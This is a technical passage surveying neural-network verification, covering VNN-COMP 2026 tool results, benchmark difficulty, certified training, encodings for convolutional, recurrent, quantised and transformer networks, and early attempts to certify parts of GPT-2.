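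The lattice networks are smaller than their parameter counts indicate, because the counts include many zeros. In their natural form, the networks have many separate computation paths, but most tools accept only fully connected networks. The benchmark's designer, James Ferlez, therefore stacked the paths into ordinary layers, which filled the weight matrices with zeros. The networks also have only two inputs, so a tool can divide the input region into small squares, over which most neurons are stable.

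The Cersyve networks show the opposite effect. Each network combines a control policy, the system's dynamics and a safety certificate, which is a function that shows that the controlled system stays safe once it is in a safe state. Each query covers every state in a bounded space instead of a small region around one example. Three tools solved all 12 queries in 2026, but SuperSimple, the baseline tool that never splits, proved none of the six UNSAT queries. On the CORA networks, which have more than a hundred times as many parameters, it proved 21 of the 25 queries that the best tools could prove.

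The larger input region is a likely reason. Its effect is clearest when the network stays the same, as in the Reluplex experiment where raising the margin from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplied the solving time by 2,400.

### Making a network harder without changing its function

Comparisons between benchmarks can't isolate the effect of unstable neurons, because the networks also differ in many other ways. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, avoids this problem by turning the network in an existing query into one that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons.

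An active neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum b always lies between 1 and 3. It is stable, and its output is simply b. But b can also be written as

2 + ReLU(b − 2) − ReLU(2 − b)

Both new ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. The constant 2 can move into the biases of the next layer, so the network gains only one neuron.

The outputs stay the same, but the bounds get looser. At b = 2, both ReLUs should output 0, but their triangles allow any value up to 0.5. The expression can then take any value from 1.5 to 2.5, while the original neuron gave exactly 2. A case split removes the error, and choosing the case for one new neuron also determines it for the other. But if the tool treats 40 neurons this way, the solver may have to check up to 2⁴⁰ extra combinations.

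The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark has 120 queries based on two older image benchmarks, a set of digit networks and ACAS Xu. Li and Nguyen proposed it because many existing queries had become too easy or too hard to show differences between tools. They set a time limit for the altered queries that is three times as long as the limit for the originals.

ReluSplitter also shows that two networks can compute the same function while one is much harder to verify, so difficulty depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function.

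### Training and width

Certified training is a way to make networks easier to verify. It rewards correct answers, as ordinary training does, but also rewards provable bounds around them. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a certified training method called MTL-IBP, which combines errors on attacked images with errors computed from interval bounds. α,β-CROWN then checked the robustness of each classifier on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

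It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%. These timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing time. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classified correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved robust.

| Dataset and margin | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
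| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The two rows in each pair have the same dataset, margin and training method, so comparing them gives fairly good evidence about the effect of network size. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at a margin of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and raised them by 70% on TinyImageNet. Widening made no difference at 8/255.

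On CIFAR-10, there are far fewer timeouts at a margin of 8/255 than at 2/255, even though the allowed change to each pixel is four times as large. This is partly because the 8/255 networks misclassify about 43% of images without any change, and such an image already counts as a violation. Leaving out misclassified images raises the standard network's timeout rate at 8/255 from 1.3% to 2.3%, which is still much lower than the 7.9% at 2/255. Training for a larger margin probably also pushes the network towards weights that give tighter bounds and fewer unstable neurons. However, it lowers accuracy by more than 26 percentage points.

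This is consistent with the Reluplex result, where the network stayed the same. A larger region makes queries about one network harder, but training a new network for that region can more than offset the added difficulty. Training can also matter when accuracy hardly changes, as with the pair of digit classifiers that Wu and colleagues compared on sheared images.

The timeouts also make it harder to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But α,β-CROWN left 14.33% of the wide network's queries unresolved, so its true share of robust images could be from 60.3% to 74.6%. The range for the standard network is 66.0% to 72.6%, so the wide network may be the more robust one.

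Kaulen turned these results into a competition benchmark of 60 queries, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. The time limit averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 queries, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

### SMT-based tools in the competition

The table shows the top five of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition's main track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Score | Solved | SAT | UNSAT |
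|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 |

NeuralSAT is the only entrant whose team describes it as an SMT-style solver with clause learning. It proved more queries UNSAT than PyRAT but found fewer violations. Its developers say it runs without tuning for individual benchmarks.

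NeuralSAT had placed second in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Both reports list the same version of its code. Unless that is a copying error, the tool's fall to fourth place reflects stronger rivals and new benchmarks.

Marabou last competed in 2024, when it came third with a score of 751.0, or fourth in a corrected ranking that Brix and colleagues published after fixing a formatting problem with other tools' answers. It solved 1,394 queries, compared with 2,285 for α,β-CROWN. It scored 0 on the text benchmark SafeNLP, where it received 402 penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples.

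The table gives the number of UNSAT verdicts on eight benchmarks in 2024 and shows where Marabou fell behind. PyRAT is a useful comparison because it ran on the same type of machine as Marabou that year, with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Marabou | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 134 | 137 | 139 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
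| Sheared digits | 342,000–855,000 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 46 | 91 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 0 | 67 | 117 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 0 | 48 | 131 |

Marabou was close to the best tool on the first five benchmarks, but it proved none of the queries on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It could load these networks, since it found 73 violations on them, only two fewer than α,β-CROWN. Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because PyRAT proved 115 of these queries on the same type of machine. The more likely cause is that Simplex has to handle a linear program with a variable for every neuron, and 100 seconds per query may be too short for that on networks with millions of parameters.

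Even the leading tool has improved only gradually on CIFAR-100, from 149 of 200 queries in 2024 to 160 in 2026. The two sets of images may differ, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in 2026, less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including optimised linear bounds and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that the team describes as "maybe new".

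The same two researchers also worked on nnenum, an older tool that came 11th with a score of 489.3. Comparing it with Vibecheck isn't quite fair, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and entered about half as many benchmarks. Still, Vibecheck's result suggests that the published techniques are now clear enough for a small team with an AI assistant to build a leading verifier quickly.

The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck. This is encouraging for code written largely by an AI system, although the competition can miss wrong UNSAT verdicts.

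### What the scores leave out

On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a tool can score 100 and still leave many queries unsolved. α,β-CROWN got 100 points on the certified-training benchmark by solving 38 of 60 queries. Its total of 2344 out of a possible 2400 mostly reflects how often it was the best tool or close to it.

Every benchmark also has the same weight. One of the 12 Cersyve queries can be worth 8.3 points, while one of the 1,080 SafeNLP queries is worth about 0.09. A tool that handles many kinds of networks can therefore outrank one that solves more queries in total.

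The competition gives no bonus for speed within the time limit and no credit for later answers. Most benchmarks are limited to six hours in total, so the limit per query is usually between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. An engineer who certifies an aircraft component could wait for days, but the competition doesn't measure what the tools can do in that time. Participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, which may favour problems that their tools can already handle.

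An UNSAT verdict earns the same ten points with or without a proof. NNV can even use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A tool such as PICID, which spends time writing a checkable proof, would earn no extra points for it and would probably solve fewer queries. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for UNSAT verdicts as a longer-term goal.

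## Limits on network architecture

Most SMT experiments use networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Other architectures add different constraints to the formula, some of which cannot be expressed in linear arithmetic.

| Network type | What it adds to the formula | Can linear arithmetic with case splits express it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Very many linear equations | Yes |
| Recurrent, with ReLUs | A copy of the network for every step | Yes, for a fixed number of steps |
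| Binarised | Sign functions | Yes |
| Quantised | Rounding and clipping | Yes, but with many cases per neuron |
| Transformer | Products, exponentials and divisions | No |

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. It stores few weights, but the SMT formula needs a separate equation for each filter at each position. A layer that applies 32 3×3 filters to a CIFAR-10 image and keeps the image's width and height has only 896 parameters but 32,768 output neurons, each with its own equation and ReLU.

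Each equation involves at most 27 of the 3,072 input values, so the equations have fewer than 900,000 non-zero coefficients in total. Converting the layer to a fully connected one would produce a matrix with about 100 million entries, over 99% of them zeros. Many early verifiers did this anyway. *CNN-Cert* (2018) introduced a method that uses the convolution directly, and its experiments showed that the conversion can be inefficient.

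Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-Reluplex*, present a way to use Reluplex on convolutional networks, but it leaves the convolution out of the query:

1. Run the network on a correctly classified image and store the features, which are the values that reach the fully connected layers.
2. Use Reluplex to search for features within a margin δ of the stored ones that change the label.
3. If Reluplex finds some, work backwards through the pooling and convolutional layers to an image that would produce them. For a convolutional layer this is a linear problem, because the known outputs determine the phase of every ReLU.

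Xu and colleagues tested this on one digit-recognition network with just over 4,000 ReLUs, about the size of the networks that CNN-Abs handled. For one image of a 6, Reluplex found no violation at a margin of 0.2. At 0.3 the label could change to 5, and at 0.5 also to 8. They then retrained the network on images generated this way. Its accuracy on new images of the same kind rose from 0% to 99.65%, while its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

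However, the margin applies to the features, not the pixels. An UNSAT verdict covers only images whose features stay within the margin, and the method doesn't calculate how much the pixels can change before the features leave it. The images it generates can also be far from the original, because step 3 doesn't limit the distance.

The backward step through max-pooling can also fail, because it lowers every value above the new maximum but never raises any. If a window contains 1, 1, 5 and 6, a new maximum of 4 correctly gives 1, 1, 4 and 4, but a new maximum of 7 leaves the window unchanged, with a maximum of 6. The resulting image may therefore not be a violation, so it has to be run through the network to check. Conv-Reluplex relies on the 2017 solver, and its newest dated reference is from 2018, so it is poor evidence of what current tools can do.

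Recent work on larger convolutional networks mostly computes bounds without an SMT search. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, which runs eight methods for computing bounds, including DeepPoly, on graphics processors. Its 44 test networks include convolutional and residual networks with millions of neurons. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) uses a geometric method to compute the set of possible outputs.

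Memory limits the bound-based methods too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on a single GPU. They adapt two techniques from large-model training to spread these matrices over several GPUs.

### Graph networks

A graph neural network takes a set of linked items as input and passes information along the links. Marabou can verify such a network if the user writes out its constraints by hand. Wu and colleagues describe an application of Marabou to Decima, a graph network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. The property to verify was that users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. Marabou proved this property on the original network for the vast majority of the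 job profiles examined, but found violations for some.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state h from each step to the next:

hₜ = ReLU(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + c)

The simplest way to verify a recurrent network is to unroll it, writing one copy of its constraints for each step. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network, but a state of 100 neurons and a sequence of 50 items produce 5,000 ReLUs. An UNSAT result also applies only to sequences of the chosen length.

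Marabou's users have applied the same idea to robot navigation. To check whether a robot can get stuck in a loop, they encode k copies of its control network together with the robot's movements, and require the last state to equal the first. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou found such loops in cases where gradient-based searches found none.

An invariant can cover sequences of every length. It is a condition on the state that holds at the start and that no step can break. Suppose the state is a single number with h₀ = 0 and

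hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

where each xₜ is between 0 and 1. The property is that h never reaches 2.5. The condition h ≤ 2 is an invariant, because the next state is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the property always holds. The proof needs only one copy of the network.

Finding the right invariant is the difficult part. In the example, h ≤ 1 is not an invariant because the next state can be 1.5. h ≤ 3 is an invariant, but it is too weak to exclude 2.5.

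Some recurrent networks can be verified without a solver. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) studies a classifier for jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. The classifier's state and output are linear in the inputs, so the method can calculate the interval of possible outputs exactly. Each step multiplies the interval's width by a factor and adds the effect of a new perturbation. The "contraction" in the title means that this factor must be less than 1. If every step adds 1, a factor of 0.9 keeps the width below 10, but with a factor of 1.1 it reaches about 138,000 after 100 steps.

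More complex recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, use sigmoids and multiply variables. They therefore have some of the same problems as transformers.

### Binarised networks

In a binarised network, the weights and the hidden neurons' outputs can only be 1 or −1. A neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. If the inputs are also binary, the whole query is a SAT problem without any arithmetic.

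For example, suppose a neuron has the weights 1, −1 and 1. Let xᵢ be true when input i is 1, and let y be true when the output is 1. Then y is true exactly when at least two of "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" are true, which takes six clauses:

- not y, or x₁, or not x₂
- not y, or x₁, or x₃
- not y, or not x₂, or x₃
- y, or not x₁, or x₂
- y, or not x₁, or not x₃
- y, or x₂, or not x₃

Neurons with hundreds of inputs need a more compact way of counting, with extra variables for the partial counts.

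If the network reads ordinary pixel values, its first layer still needs arithmetic. An SMT solver can then treat the sign function as two linear cases, much like a ReLU:

(b ≥ 0 and f = 1) or (b < 0 and f = −1)

The linear relaxation of the sign function is looser than that of a ReLU. The triangle around a ReLU gets thinner as the neuron's lower and upper bounds approach 0. The sign function jumps at 0, so any convex relaxation must allow every output between −1 and 1 at that input, however narrow the bounds are. Better bounds therefore help only if they make the neuron stable or restrict its possible outputs at inputs other than 0.

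### Quantised networks

A quantised network stores its values as small integers, often 8 bits each, so it can run on cheaper hardware. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, rescales it, rounds it to an integer and clips it to the permitted range.

Verifying the original network can give the wrong verdict for its quantised version. Suppose two neurons each compute 0.4x, the output y is their sum, and x is 1, 2 or 3. The original network's output is always at least 0.8, but if each neuron rounds to the nearest integer, the output for x = 1 is 0. A query with the forbidden output y < 0.5 is therefore UNSAT for the original network and SAT for the quantised version.

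SMT solvers can represent fixed-size integers as bit-vectors, in which each bit is a true-or-false variable. Additions and multiplications become logical circuits, and a SAT solver searches for bit values that satisfy the resulting formula. To multiply x by 5, for example, the circuit shifts the bits of x by two places, which gives 4x, and adds x. This encoding reproduces the rounding exactly, but the formula becomes very large. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 multiplications, and with 8-bit weights it can need about 80,000 additions of binary numbers. The encoding also removes the linear equations that simplex and symbolic bounds depend on.

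Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the property is a bit-vector formula. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger, so these queries are probably harder in the worst case than queries about real-valued ReLU networks.

The proof relies on queries that state the number of bits as an ordinary number. "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters to write, so a violating input can be exponentially longer than the query. If the number of bits is fixed at 8, a violating input is short, and running the network once confirms it, so the problem is in NP, like its real-valued counterpart. For 8-bit networks, the size of the formula is probably the more important obstacle.

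Marabou offers an alternative to bit-vectors. Wu and colleagues describe work that encodes quantised networks with two special constraints, Round and Clip. This encoding keeps the weighted sums as linear equations, but rounding to an 8-bit integer can have up to 256 cases, compared with two for a ReLU. Users also have to write these constraints by hand, because mainstream platforms such as PyTorch can't save quantised models in the standard ONNX format.

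*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) over-approximates the error that quantisation introduces, without using SMT. A verifier can then prove the property for the original network with a margin that covers this error, as for floating-point errors. But quantisation errors are much larger, so they need a larger margin, which makes the proof more likely to fail.

### Attention

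Transformers are the basis of current language models. They split text or images into pieces called tokens and represent each token by a vector. Their attention heads then let every token take in information from others. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, one head has these constraints (without biases):

1. qᵢ = Qxᵢ, kᵢ = Kxᵢ and vᵢ = Vxᵢ
2. aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d
3. eᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ)
4. sᵢⱼ(eᵢ₁ + … + eᵢₙ) = eᵢⱼ
5. oᵢ = sᵢ₁v₁ + … + sᵢₙvₙ

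Training fixes the matrices Q, K and V, so the first line is linear. The second line scores how relevant token j is to token i by multiplying the d entries of qᵢ by those of kⱼ and adding up the products. Lines 3 and 4 are the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output oᵢ is the weighted average of the vectors vⱼ.

Only line 1 can be expressed in linear arithmetic. Lines 2, 4 and 5 multiply variables, and line 3 contains an exponential. Most transformers also normalise each vector by dividing it by a measure of its spread, which involves a square root.

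Even small models give many products of two variables. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each and d = 64. Each token attends to itself and to the tokens before it, so a prompt of 20 tokens gives about 3.9 million such products.

Case splits can't make constraints that multiply two variables linear, because the product remains nonlinear however narrow the variables' ranges become. Some algorithms can always decide constraints with products of real numbers, but they are extremely slow. If the constraints also contain exponentials, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

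Marabou 2.0 supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear constraints, but its complete search covers only the piecewise linear ones. According to Wu and colleagues, in 2024 it had a refinement loop only for the sigmoid and tanh functions. If its linear relaxation of another nonlinear function was too loose, it could not tighten the relaxation at a spurious counterexample.

### Bounds for attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced what it describes as the first robustness verifier for transformers, which uses linear bounds instead of SMT. Later work has mostly tried to tighten these bounds. Interval bounds are loose for products. For example, if a query q and a key k both equal x, and x is between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

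*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses adjustable linear bounds for products. One of its two methods interpolates between known bounds. If x and y are between −1 and 1, for example, xy is at least x + y − 1 and at least −x − y − 1. Any weighted average of these two bounds is also valid, so a verifier can choose the weights that best suit the property it is checking, as α,β-CROWN does with the slopes of its ReLU bounds. Huang and colleagues, who include several of Marabou's developers, report that their approach verified many queries that existing methods couldn't.

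*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that if each score has a known range, an attention head's largest and smallest outputs occur when every score is at one end of its range. For fixed values vⱼ, raising a token's score increases the softmax-weighted average only if that token's value is above the current average. The output is therefore largest when the tokens with the largest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest.

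Suppose three tokens have the values 3, 1 and 0, and each score is between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest possible weighted average is about 1.94, reached when the first score is 0.5 and the other two are −0.5. Bounding each weight separately gives about 2.30, because it allows weights that add up to more than 1.

These methods still handle only small transformers well. The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved fewer than half of the queries about them in 2024.

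### Language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies verification without SMT to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Its method represents sets of values by polynomials with constraints, which preserves the products in the attention scores and the fact that the attention weights add up to 1.

One study tested whether two attention heads, which earlier work had identified as detecting repeated names, keep attending most to the same token when every entry of every token's vector changes by up to ε. On a set of 60 sentences with ε = 0.0005, its method certified one head on all 60 and the other on only one. At ε = 0.002, it couldn't certify either head. Because the method is incomplete, a failure to certify doesn't show that the head's attention shifts.

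These first-layer results are proofs, but those for deeper layers and for the whole model are weaker. There, the method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which was 2 for the whole of GPT-2. They call the results sound and report that attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case. They also give a version with a proven but looser error bound.

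The method was difficult to scale further. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases, although sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

The certified regions are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to swap a token for its nearest neighbour, so the region contains no prompt other than the original. The certificate can help researchers judge how stable a mechanism inside the model is, but it gives no guarantee about any other text a user might type.

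*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses convex optimisation to bound the output of a single attention head in one chosen direction.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an SMT solver only on circuits, which are small parts of a model that carry out a particular task. At the scale of GPT-2, the researchers removed the normalisation and replaced some attention heads with short programs. They then verified a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. This set is small enough to run the circuit on every prompt, so the experiment doesn't yet show an advantage over exhaustive testing. The result also applies only to the modified model, not the original GPT-2.

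SMT solvers have also checked small text classifiers. To its authors' knowledge, *NLP Verification* (2024) was the first paper to use an SMT-based verifier to certify robustness in language processing.

Large open-weight language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, thousands of times as many as GPT-2 small. They generate answers one token at a time and feed each token back into the model, so a query about a whole answer would need constraints for every step, as with an unrolled recurrent network.

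Even a much faster verifier would need a property to check. People can write "the next token stays the same" as a set of inequalities, but nobody knows how to do this for "the answer is true" or "the answer doesn't help someone build a weapon". Researchers have formalised some narrower requirements. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), for example, formalises fairness properties and uses zonotopes, a type of geometric over-approximation. A second network could classify answers as harmful or harmless, but the proof would depend on that network's classifications.

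*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes relating types of transformers to simpler models of computation whose abilities and limits are well understood. This could give general results about what an architecture can compute, but verification would still require defining what counts as a bad answer.
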